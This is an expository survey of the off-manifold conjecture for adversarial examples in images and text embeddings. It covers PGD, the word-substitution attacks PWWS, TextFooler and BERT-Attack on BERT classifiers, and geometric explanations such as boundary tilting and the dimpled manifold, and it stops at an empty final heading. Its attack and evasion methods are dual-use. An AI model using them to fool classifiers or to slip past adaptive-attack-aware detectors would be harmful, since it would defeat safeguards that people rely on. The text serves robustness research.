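# The off-manifold conjecture for adversarial examples, in images and in text embeddings

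## Adversarial examples, data manifolds and the conjecture

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misjudges them, although their true label has not changed. The off-manifold conjecture is that these inputs tend to lie outside the data manifold, the thin, low-dimensional part of the space of possible inputs that natural data are assumed to fill. The idea comes from work on images in the mid-2010s. Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, then tested it on the vectors that language models compute from text. Researchers use the conjecture's name for claims of quite different strength.

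### Adversarial images

A classifier receives a greyscale image as a list of numbers $x$, one per pixel. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, define an adversarial example as an altered image $\tilde{x} = x + \delta$ that the classifier $f$ gets wrong, so that $f(\tilde{x}) \neq y$, where $y$ is the correct label. They also require $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, so no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. This bound is a proxy for human judgment. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, a person sees the same picture, and the correct label is presumably still $y$.

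How small an adversarial change must be depends on the images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that a file with 8 bits per pixel cannot record differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to them. They fooled GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with changes of about that size. Work on handwritten characters allows much larger changes. Stutz and colleagues let each pixel's value change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is visible but generally leaves the character readable.

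The usual way to find $\delta$ is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail. The attacker needs the model's internals, because the method uses the gradient of the loss $L$, a number that rises as the model's output moves away from the correct label. PGD starts at a random point inside the allowed region and shifts every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. It then moves any pixel that has strayed past the bound back to it, and repeats:

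$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of allowed changes, and $\Pi$ the projection of the perturbed image back onto a box around the original. This projection does not depend on the data manifold, and the search can move in any direction inside the box.

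For a few images, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as a sign that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. Stutz and colleagues ran PGD for up to 40 steps from each of five starting points, stopping as soon as the predicted label changed.

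### Adversarial texts

A word can't be changed by a tiny amount, as a pixel value can be changed by 1/255. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for the open-source text-attack library TextAttack, points out that any two different texts are visibly different. Attackers therefore look for texts that either look similar to the original, such as ones with typos, or mean the same thing. The text version of the conjecture is based on the second kind, particularly word-substitution attacks, which replace words with near-synonyms until a classifier's output changes.

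*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) states the requirement formally as $F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X)$ and $\mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \ge \epsilon$. The similarity score comes from another neural network, which turns sentences into vectors and places sentences with similar meanings close together. The score is a rough proxy for the actual goal, which is that people would give both texts the same label, find the same meaning in them and find the altered one fluent.

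Three of these attacks matter for the conjecture.

- Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, proposed PWWS, which looks up each word's synonyms in the lexical database WordNet and picks the one that most lowers the model's probability for the correct label. It then makes the swaps one at a time, beginning with words that the model relies on heavily and whose replacement does the most damage.
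- TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, ranks words by how much the model's score changes when it deletes each one, and then collects up to 50 close synonyms for each important word. It throws out candidates with the wrong part of speech or too low a sentence similarity, and from the rest it keeps the most similar one that flips the label, or the most damaging one if none does.
- Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, masks words instead of deleting them to find the important ones, and has the language model BERT propose replacements that fit the surrounding sentence. It tries the proposals on one important word after another and keeps the most damaging one wherever none succeeds outright.

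The edits can be tiny. Ren and colleagues changed "funny" to "laughable" in a film review, and a classifier's rating went from positive with 97% confidence to negative with 75% confidence. Across a sample of film reviews, BERT-Attack cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 90.9% to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words.

The second of those percentages, accuracy under attack, is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attacker has tried to change each one. TextAttack gives an example with 200 reviews. The model misclassified 43 before the attack, which skipped them. The attack made the model misclassify 128 of the remaining 157, leaving 29 correct answers out of 200, or 14.5%.

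An attacker without limits could rewrite a positive review until it became a negative one. Nguyen and Luu therefore capped the share of changed words at 30% for short news items and 10% for longer reviews, and required a similarity of at least 0.84. They also allowed at most 50 candidate replacements per word and limited how often the attack could query the model. These limits affect which texts count as adversarial examples. When Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on news items, it changed 22% of the words and the average similarity was only 0.57, so many of those texts would presumably have failed Nguyen and Luu's later test.

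All three attacks stop once the label flips, so their outputs tend to lie just past the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches from one label to another. Measurements of how far these texts lie from natural ones therefore cover only the first success of each search, and searching further could give different distances.

### The manifold and the distance to it

Hang a sheet of paper in a room. An ant on the sheet needs two numbers to state its position, while a fly in the room needs three. The paper's intrinsic dimension is two, the ambient dimension is three, and the codimension is the difference, one: there is a single independent direction that leads off the sheet. Bending the paper changes none of these counts. A manifold is a set of this kind, possibly curved, that looks flat from close enough. If the fly hovers near the paper, its projection is the nearest point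 on the sheet, and the length of the gap is its distance to the manifold. For a point $x$ and a manifold $\mathcal{M}$,

$$\pi(x) = \arg\min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - m\|_2, \qquad d(x) = \|x - \pi(x)\|_2.$$

An image of 28 by 28 pixels has an ambient dimension of 784. Most settings of those 784 pixel values look like static. Handwritten letters vary in far fewer ways, such as slant, size and stroke thickness. When Stutz and colleagues trained generative models of small character images, they used ten latent variables for each class. Ten was a modelling choice, and nobody had measured the intrinsic dimension. If it were ten, the codimension would be 774.

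In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), Khoury and Hadfield-Menell treat codimension as central to the problem, because each added dimension off the manifold is another direction in which to build an attack. But high codimension also makes the conjecture harder to test, because random noise moves a point almost entirely off the manifold too. For a ten-dimensional manifold in 784 dimensions, a small step in a random direction from a point on the manifold has, on average, only 10/784 of its squared length (about 1.3%) along the manifold.

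Nobody has a formula for the manifold of handwriting, let alone of English prose, so researchers measure every distance in this literature to an estimate built from samples. The existence of a thin manifold is also an assumption about the data.

### How a text becomes a point

Distances between texts can be measured only after an encoder has given the texts coordinates. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the encoder that most of the text work uses. BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and places a classification token, CLS, in front. For each token it looks up a fixed vector, the token embedding, and adds information about the token's position. These vectors pass through a stack of layers (12 in the smaller version). In every layer, each token's vector takes in a weighted mixture of all the others. The last layer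 outputs a contextual embedding for each token, a vector of 768 numbers that depends on the whole text.

The CLS token stands for no word, so its final vector can serve as a summary of the text, and the classifier uses only this vector. The classifier multiplies the CLS embedding $c$ by a matrix $W$ with one row of 768 weights per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p = \mathrm{softmax}(cW^\top)$. With two labels, $W$ has 1,536 weights, and the boundary between the labels is a flat surface in the 768-dimensional space. A word swap changes the predicted label only if it moves the CLS embedding across this boundary.

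Devlin and colleagues warn that the CLS vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until the model has been fine-tuned, or trained further on labelled examples of a task. Even then, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, it drops contextual information that other tokens and earlier layers hold. The manifold of text embeddings therefore depends on the model, its training and the vector one picks. Nguyen and Luu picked the CLS vector for BERT and its close relative RoBERTa, and the last token's vector for XLNet.

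### From "pockets" to text

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported adversarial examples in deep networks and suggested that they occupy low-probability "pockets". The pockets would be so rare that a test set hardly ever contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies near every test image, much as rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every real number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, applied this analogy to a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers correctly for every irrational number but misclassifies every rational one. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so the classifier passes any random test, although mistakes lie arbitrarily close to every input. Such a classifier is possible, but Szegedy and colleagues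 did not explain in detail why training would produce one, beyond pointing to the high nonlinearity of deep networks.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued almost the reverse, that networks are too linear. If a model computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs with average weight size $m$, an attacker who shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$. With enough inputs, many invisible changes add up to a large change in the sum. Tanay and Griffin replied that the original sum also grows with $n$, so the ratio of the change to the original sum stays the same. They enlarged digit images from 28 to 200 pixels a side and found that the changes needed to fool a linear classifier looked no different.

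Their own proposal was geometric. The data occupy a submanifold of the image space, and a class boundary can separate the classes correctly on the submanifold while also extending beyond it. If the boundary runs close alongside the data, a small step off the submanifold crosses the boundary. Nguyen and Luu credit this paper with the conjecture, though Goodfellow and colleagues had already made a similar claim, that classifiers work on natural data and fail at points that are improbable under the data distribution.

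Experiments followed within two years, with mixed results. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a synthetic dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. Stutz and colleagues cite that work both as a source of the manifold account and as evidence that some adversarial examples lie on the manifold. Meanwhile, others built defences that move a suspect image back to a learned manifold before classifying it. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), by Adi Shamir and colleagues, reviews this line of work and proposes its own model. All of this work concerned images. In 2022, Nguyen and Luu asked whether the conjecture carries over to text and concluded that it does for contextual embeddings.

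The conjecture is still one of several competing explanations for adversarial examples. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists it alongside local linearity and non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well but change under tiny perturbations. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes another cause, a mismatch in dimension between the perceptual manifolds of humans and machines.

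### Four readings of the conjecture

Nguyen and Luu write in their abstract that adversarial images "tend to leave" the data manifold. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) states the conjecture that adversarial examples "do not lie inside" it. These are different claims, and people have read the conjecture in other ways too. It helps to separate the descriptive, explanatory, exclusive and practical readings.

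On the descriptive reading, adversarial examples usually lie off the manifold. Testing this requires estimating the manifold and measuring whether adversarial inputs lie farther from it than natural inputs that were not used in the estimate. A clearly greater distance supports the claim, while a large overlap between the two sets of distances counts against it. For images, though, a greater distance alone is weak evidence, because random noise also moves them off the manifold. A better test compares adversarial changes with harmless changes of the same size. Nguyen and Luu did this by replacing words with random synonyms at the same average rate as the attack.

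The explanatory reading adds that the model errs because the input has left the manifold. Distances from the manifold cannot establish this. Noise also moves images off the manifold, yet classifiers usually still label them correctly because, as Tanay and Griffin observe, a random step in a high-dimensional space rarely heads toward the decision boundary. Leaving the manifold is therefore not enough to cause an error, and the direction must matter too. An intervention would give better evidence. For instance, one could add dimensions off the manifold without changing the data, then check whether the classifier becomes easier to attack. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell make a similar argument, using a classifier that is right everywhere on the manifold but wrong at many points near it. If attacks that stayed on the manifold succeeded as easily with equally small changes, there would be much less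 reason to accept this reading.

The exclusive reading, that no adversarial example lies on the manifold, is false for images, even if its wording persists. A single counterexample is enough to refute it. Stutz and colleagues require that the classifier get the counterexample $\tilde{x}$ wrong while the original label $y$ remains the most probable under the true distribution of the data, so that $p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x})$ for every other label $y'$. Gilmer and colleagues found such cases in synthetic data, and Stutz and colleagues constructed them for images of characters, clothing and faces, using learned approximations of the manifold.

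For text, the exclusive reading depends on how "manifold" is defined. Someone could easily write a fluent adversarial review, such as one that calls a film laughable. If the manifold were the set of vectors of all possible natural texts, that review would lie on it by definition, and the conjecture would be false without any measurement. The conjecture is an empirical claim about text only if "manifold" means the region where the vectors of natural texts usually lie.

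The practical reading is that adversarial inputs lie far enough from the manifold to be detected, or to be corrected by projection. *GeoDetect* (2026), a detector for models that embed images and captions in a shared space, states a strong version as a lemma. Under its assumptions, clean embeddings lie within $\alpha$ of the manifold and adversarial ones at least $\gamma$ away, with $\gamma > \alpha$. If this held for every input, a distance threshold between $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ would detect every attack without false alarms. The practical reading can hold even if the explanatory one is false, because a detector can use a by-product of the attack.

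The practical reading does not follow from the descriptive one either. Suppose a threshold flags 95% of adversarial inputs and 5% of clean ones, and one input in a thousand is adversarial. About 51 inputs in every thousand are then flagged, and 50 of them are clean. Evidence for the practical reading would be a low detection error rate at realistic proportions of adversarial inputs or, for correction, accuracy that recovers under attack without falling on clean inputs. Either result must also hold under an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the check and searches for inputs that flip the label while staying close to the estimated manifold.

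## How a classifier can fail just off the manifold

Training corrects a classifier only at its training data, which lie on or near the manifold, so it doesn't determine the labels the classifier gives a short distance away. Suppose all the data lie along a horizontal line, with one class to the left of some point and the other to the right. A vertical boundary through that point separates the classes perfectly, and so does a boundary through the same point at an angle of one degree to the line. No test on natural data could distinguish the two classifiers. But a data point one unit from the crossing has to move a full unit to change its label with the vertical boundary, and only about 0.017 units, almost perpendicular to the line, with the slanted one.

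### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin worked this out for linear classifiers. Take two classes of images with mean images $i$ and $j$, and put the origin halfway between the means. The nearest-centroid classifier gives each image the label of the closer mean, so its boundary is perpendicular to the unit vector $b$ that points along the line joining the means. Any other linear classifier has a boundary perpendicular to some unit vector $c$, and the angle $\delta$ between $c$ and $b$ is its deviation angle. To keep the algebra short, we assume that this boundary also passes through the origin.

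Now reflect the mean $i$ in the boundary. The reflection $m$ is the nearest point that receives the other label with equal confidence. For the nearest-centroid classifier, $m$ coincides with $j$, so flipping the label means turning the average image of one class into the average image of the other. If the boundary runs close to $i$, then $m$ is almost the same image as $i$. Tanay and Griffin define the strength of the adversarial examples by comparing the two gaps:

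$$s = \arctan\frac{\|j-m\|}{\|i-m\|}$$

The mean $i$ lies $\|i\|\cos\delta$ from the boundary, so $\|i-m\| = 2\|i\|\cos\delta$. The points $i$, $j$ and $m$ lie on a circle around the origin, with $i$ and $j$ at opposite ends of a diameter, so their triangle has a right angle at $m$, and $\|j-m\| = 2\|i\|\sin\delta$. The ratio $\|j-m\|/\|i-m\|$ is therefore $\tan\delta$, so the adversarial strength $s$ equals the deviation angle $\delta$.

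A large deviation angle need not cost any accuracy. Let $z$ be a direction in which the data hardly vary, and write $c = \cos\theta\, u + \sin\theta\, z$, where $u$ is perpendicular to $z$ and $\theta$ measures how far the boundary has tilted. Suppose the data have a normal distribution centred on the boundary, with variance $v_u$ along $u$ and $v_z$ along $z$. If the variances were equal, the cloud of points would be round, and turning the boundary by an angle $\theta$ would sweep out two opposite wedges holding a share $\theta/\pi$ of the points. If they are unequal, one can stretch the $z$ axis until the cloud is round. Stretching changes a tilt of $x$ into a tilt of $\arctan(\sqrt{v_z/v_u}\,\tan x)$. The share of points that change label when the tilt goes from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ is therefore

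$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v_u}}\tan\theta_2\right) - \arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v_u}}\tan\theta_1\right)\right].$$

In Tanay and Griffin's example, $v_u = 1$ and $v_z = 0.000001$, and the tilt goes from 9 to 81 degrees (10% to 90% of a right angle). The square root in the formula is 0.001 and the two tangents are 0.158 and 6.314, so the fraction of points that change label is $(0.006314 - 0.000158)/\pi \approx 0.00196$, or about 0.2%. If $z$ is perpendicular to $b$ and the boundary has no other deviation, the adversarial strength also rises from 9 to 81 degrees, and each class mean ends up 6.3 times closer to the boundary. At a tilt of 89 degrees, the means are 57 times closer than at the start, and 1.8% of the points have changed label. The boundary can tilt without changing any labels only if the data have no variance along $z$.

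The formula shows that a boundary can tilt with little loss of accuracy, but not why training would tilt it. Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. They made a set of artificial images that a linear classifier could separate by brightness, then replaced 5% of them with pure noise. A support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) with suitable regularisation, which penalises large weights, deviated by only 3 degrees. Without regularisation, it classified every training image correctly, including the noise, but deviated by 87 degrees. With images of handwritten 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation in steps raised the angle from 4 to 83 degrees, and test error was lowest at an intermediate level. The weakly regularised classifiers relied on low-variance directions, but never on directions in which the data do not vary at all, since those cannot help to fit a stray training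 point.

So the mechanism requires the data to vary slightly in the direction of the tilt, which isn't quite what "off the manifold" suggests. Tanay and Griffin also claimed only that the boundary lies close to the data, which is narrower than the conjecture Nguyen and Luu later credited to their paper. They did not measure whether adversarial images lie farther from the data than other images do. They extended the idea to deep networks only as a hypothesis, because the noise-like perturbations looked similar.

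### The codimension argument

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell ask how much space a robust classifier must label correctly. They define a tube around the manifold $\mathcal{M}$ that contains every point within $\epsilon$ of it. A classifier resists all attacks of size at most $\epsilon$ only if it is correct throughout the tube. The tube has all $d$ dimensions of the surrounding space, even though the manifold has only $k$.

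A sample that covers the manifold well can cover almost none of the tube. Imagine a training method that guarantees correct labels only within $\epsilon$ of each of $n$ training points. For small enough $\epsilon$, the share of the tube with a guarantee is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{2\pi}{d-k}\right)^{k/2}\frac{\epsilon^k\, n}{\mathrm{vol}_k\,\mathcal{M}},$$

which goes to zero as the codimension $d-k$ grows. One of their synthetic datasets consists of two parallel squares with sides of 20, placed 2 apart, with 450 training points spaced so that every point on the squares is within 1 of a training point. For a flat surface like this, the exact version of the bound with $\epsilon = 1$ works out at about $3.5/d$. In 502 dimensions, balls of radius 1 around the training points would cover both squares completely and at most 0.7% of the tube.

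Without a guarantee, a classifier can still be correct. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, is correct throughout the tube if the training points are dense enough on the manifold, regardless of the dimension of the surrounding space. High codimension therefore makes errors possible, but whether a classifier makes them depends on how it extends its labels beyond the data.

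Neural networks apparently extend their decision boundaries badly off the data manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on two concentric circles, with 1,000 training points each, and then added empty dimensions to the space. Averaged over 20 retrainings, the networks became steadily easier to attack as the number of dimensions grew. This changed only the codimension, the number of dimensions beyond those of the manifold, so the experiment can test whether off-manifold directions help explain adversarial examples.

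They also measured the directions of adversarial changes made by a one-step gradient attack, and reported that nearly all of them pointed off the manifold. The significance of this result depends on how often random directions would do the same. The right-hand column below gives the share of random directions that would fall within the same 10 degrees, calculated from the geometry alone.

| Codimension | Adversarial changes within 10° of perpendicular to the circle | Random directions within 10° |
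|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

In low codimension, the attack clearly tends to move off the manifold. At codimension 500, it moves off slightly less directly than random noise would. Natural images are presumably closer to the high-codimension case than the low one, so the robustness results are better evidence for the argument than the angles are.

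### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* proposes an explanation for how training produces a boundary so close to the data. Shamir and colleagues picture the image manifold as a flat sheet in a higher-dimensional space, with clusters of both classes scattered across it. They propose that training fits the boundary to this sheet in two phases, rather than building upright walls between the clusters as one might expect. The boundary first clings to the sheet, moving quickly until it lies almost along the whole of it. It then dimples, bulging slightly below the sheet at clusters of one class and slightly above it at clusters of the other.

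This arrangement is easy to learn if the network's confidence changes steeply perpendicular to the sheet, because shallow dimples are then enough. That steepness also means every image has an adversarial example a tiny step above or below it. This would also explain why adversarial perturbations of a cat image don't look like the target class, because the attack moves the image perpendicular to the sheet, whereas real images of the target class lie far away along it.

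Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks, using data on a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three. Nobody can draw the boundary of a large image classifier, so for a ResNet50 network trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), they tracked the average distance from test images to the boundary. The distance fell within a few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated. The fall is consistent with clinging, but the fluctuation could have causes other than dimples, and the boundary was already quite close to the images before training began.

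For real images, they estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it. They treated this estimate as flat near each image and split each adversarial perturbation into a part along it and a part perpendicular to it. A larger ratio in the table means a more nearly perpendicular perturbation. The last column gives the distance needed for an attack restricted to moving along the estimate, divided by the distance needed for an unrestricted attack.

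| Images | Dimensions of estimate and of image | Length ÷ on-manifold part, adversarial | Same ratio, random | On-manifold attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 16 of 784 | 3.68 | 7 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet photographs | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.5 | 6.48 | 5.7 times |

Attacks restricted to the off-manifold directions needed only 1% to 3% more distance than unrestricted ones. Most of this apparently strong support follows from the number of dimensions. An attack confined to a random flat subspace with the same dimension as the manifold would need roughly the multiple of the unrestricted distance given in the fourth column, since only a small part of the gradient would lie in that subspace. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where attacks restricted to the manifold needed more distance than attacks in a random subspace would.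 Shamir and colleagues acknowledge the effect of dimension, and suggest that MNIST differs because a linear classifier can already separate its digits.

A second objection to the estimate is that clean images were much farther from their reconstructions than unrestricted attacks moved them. The average distance was 7.9 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, while the attacks moved images by about 0.3 and 0.15. The experiment compares directions and can't show that adversarial images lie farther from the manifold than clean ones. Stutz and colleagues' images are a better test of that because they come from manifolds the experimenters built.

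Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another with a different structure and training set. Shamir and colleagues also acknowledge that their model does not explain why the two networks' dimples should match. They hope the shared shape of the image manifold will turn out to be the reason.

### The dimension gap

The dimpled model is an informal picture, but Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, proved something similar for two-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Their data fall into $k$ clusters with $d$ intrinsic dimensions in a $D$-dimensional space. The dimension gap, or codimension, is $g = D - d$. Each cluster has a random offset in the larger space, with variance $\tau^2$ per dimension.

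The offset is the same for every point in a cluster, so in the $g$ extra dimensions the network sees only a constant. Training nevertheless gives those dimensions some weight, because a constant that differs between clusters helps to label them. On natural data the extra weights do no harm. An attacker, however, can change the supposed constant. If training runs to convergence, the network labels new natural points correctly with high probability, yet an off-manifold change $z_\perp$ that flips the label exists with size at most

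$$\|z_\perp\|_2 = O\left(\frac{d}{c\sqrt{k g \tau^2}}\right), \qquad \|z_\perp\|_\infty = O\left(\frac{d\sqrt{2\log 2g}}{c\, g\, \tau}\right),$$

where $c$ is the share of clusters in the rarer class. The assumptions force $\tau^2$ to shrink as $D$ grows. As a result, the straight-line size on the left levels off, while the largest change to any one coordinate, on the right, goes to zero. The theorem also provides on-manifold changes, and their straight-line size ends up comparable to that of the off-manifold ones. The advantage of leaving the manifold is therefore clear only when the attacker's limit applies to each pixel separately.

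Haldar and colleagues tested the idea by adding grey borders to MNIST digits, which raises the ambient dimension (from 784 to 1,156 for a border three pixels wide) without adding information. Networks trained on the padded digits were easier to fool, and the straight-line distance needed to fool them fell and then levelled off, as predicted. The team also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. From 64 to 320 pixels a side, the ambient dimension grew from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 to 31. All the networks were about 99% accurate, but the high-resolution ones were the most vulnerable.

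These results seem to contradict Tanay and Griffin, who enlarged digits and saw no effect, but the two studies used different classifiers and measures. The resolution test capped the change per pixel, so a larger image allowed a larger total change. That would make the attack easier under Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity argument too. The padding result for straight-line distance avoids this problem, so it is more useful.

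Researchers disagree about why networks put weight on the extra dimensions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi attribute it to the network's random initial weights, which training never corrects in directions where the data do not extend. Haldar and colleagues reply that such weights would fade if training ran to convergence. In their simulations, starting from smaller weights helped only slightly.

### Slow learning in low-variance directions

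Earlier studies tried to make classifiers robust by removing superfluous dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions of greatest variance. This did not help as expected, which suggests that superfluous dimensions are not the whole problem. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2026) proposes another cause, unfinished training. The paper redefines "on-manifold" as directions of high variance and "off-manifold" as directions of low variance, which may still carry information.

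An earlier paper by the same team, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024), contains their theorems and the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. For those cases a classifier also needs a low-variance feature, such as whether the animal has a beak.

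Gradient descent learns the second feature slowly. It uses one step size for every direction, and the step has to be small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, which is the high-variance one. For logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, Haldar and colleagues show that getting within $\eta$ of the best weights takes a number of steps of order

$$T_{\text{on}} \sim \log\frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad T_{\text{off}} \sim \left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{on}}}{\sigma_{\text{off}}}\right)^2\log\frac{1}{\eta}.$$

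With the variances from Tanay and Griffin's example, the second number is a million times the first. If the classes overlap only slightly in the high-variance directions, the loss quickly drops to a low value and then falls very slowly, so training looks finished while the boundary is still badly placed.

It follows that robustness should keep improving long after test accuracy has levelled off, and Haldar and colleagues observed this. Their networks reached almost zero loss on MNIST after about 10 epochs, but accuracy under attack kept rising over 1,000 epochs. It rose faster with a second-order method, which adapts the step to the curvature in each direction. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3, final accuracy was about 80%, compared with the 3.5% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs of ordinary training gave about 60% accuracy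 against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Haldar and colleagues quote 47% for adversarial training, the usual defence, in which the network trains on adversarial examples.

Those figures come from PGD, which may miss nearby adversarial examples. A network trained for thousands of epochs beyond zero loss may have gradients so small that the search stalls. A gradient-free attack would help settle whether the boundary moved. Robustness did not improve in networks with batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the signals between layers, so poor convergence can't fully explain their vulnerability.

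Tanay and Griffin found that classifiers relied too much on low-variance directions and recommended stronger regularisation. Haldar and colleagues find almost the opposite, that classifiers learn too little in those directions, and recommend longer training. Which diagnosis applies depends on what those directions contain. In the corrupted images they held only accidents of the training set, so using them was overfitting, but in the birds-and-insects example they hold a real difference between the classes. Real image data could well contain both kinds of direction.

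### Rival explanations

Other explanations do not involve the manifold. Several of them could be true alongside the descriptive reading, since adversarial examples might usually lie off the manifold regardless of why the model fails.

Linearity alone does not make a classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples, although it may make an attack easier when the weights are badly placed. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that many small changes add up across a weighted sum, which implies that any linear classifier with enough inputs should be vulnerable. Tanay and Griffin built a counterexample from images of 100 by 100 pixels, in which the left half was random noise and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class ignored the noise and weighted the right half evenly. Flipping its label requires changing the right half past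 mid-grey, at which point a person would change their answer too. The linear explanation is compatible with the descriptive reading, because a pattern that follows the signs of the weights will rarely look like a natural variation, but it gives the manifold no causal role.

**Predictive but fragile features.** Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks rely on non-robust features, which are predictive but fragile patterns that people don't notice. Shamir and colleagues describe the main experiment using two classes, cats and guacamole. The experimenter trains a network on both, uses it to turn each training image into an adversarial example of the other class, and trains a second network on the altered images, labeled as that other class. The second network never sees an image that looks like a cat labeled "cat", but it still classifies a good share of ordinary cats correctly. If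 Ilyas and colleagues are right, it learned the fragile patterns, which are also present in images of real cats.

The dimpled model gives a different, geometric explanation. If the first boundary passes a distance $\epsilon$ below the cats, the attack moves them $2\epsilon$ down. The second network's boundary then closely follows the displaced images and bends back up by $\epsilon$, which puts it about where the first one was. Both accounts predict the result, so the experiment does not show which is correct. The features account more easily explains why attacks transfer, since two networks trained on similar data would learn the same patterns.

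Shamir and colleagues think the two views may be complementary, with fragile features corresponding to off-manifold directions. This is possible only under the looser definition of off-manifold, because a feature that predicts labels in natural images must vary among them, so it can't lie wholly in directions where the data do not vary. If fragile features account for most adversarial examples, the strict explanatory reading is wrong, and only a claim about low-variance directions remains.

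Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. This works if few features are active at once, but the features' directions overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can nudge many overlapping features so that the small errors add up on one target.

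The superposition explanation predicts that more superposition means less robustness. Gorton and Lewis tested this directly in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These networks have no classes, so "vulnerability" here means a larger reconstruction error. When the features were made rarer, superposition increased, and so did vulnerability, apart from one dip. Adversarial training reduced superposition. For the image classifier ResNet18, the researchers had to infer superposition from how well a second network could separate its activity into features. The second network did this better for robust versions of ResNet18. In the last group of layers, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, while a one-step attack barely changed the number. Nobody can yet reduce superposition in a real network and see whether robustness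 follows. The explanation fits the descriptive reading well, at least for a network's internal vectors, because an input that slightly activates hundreds of unrelated features would be unusual. The cause would be interference inside the network, and spare dimensions in the input would matter less.

**Oversized class regions.** In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli study the region of inputs that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. They sample this region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the confidence passes 90%. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the samples spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, whereas photographs from one class spread over roughly 10 to 20, depending on the measure. A region that extends along nearly every dimension should pass close to every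 image. Networks with smaller regions should therefore be more robust, and this prediction held across 18 networks.

The comparison is imperfect because the human "cat" region also has full dimension if it is defined in the same way. People would still accept a cat photograph with a little noise added in any direction. The sampling also starts from noise that already spreads over every dimension. A slight change to that noise is enough for a fragile network to accept it, so the samples stay spread out. The measured dimension may therefore partly restate the fragility it is meant to explain. The paper's toy model, which treats the region as an ellipsoid, also leaves part of the distance unexplained. It puts a random point about 7 units from a full-dimensional region, while a change of 8/255 per pixel moves a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.7.

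This is the closest of the four rival explanations to the conjecture. Almost all of such a region lies far from any natural photograph, so an attack that takes the shortest route into it will probably leave the data manifold.

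## What experiments on images found

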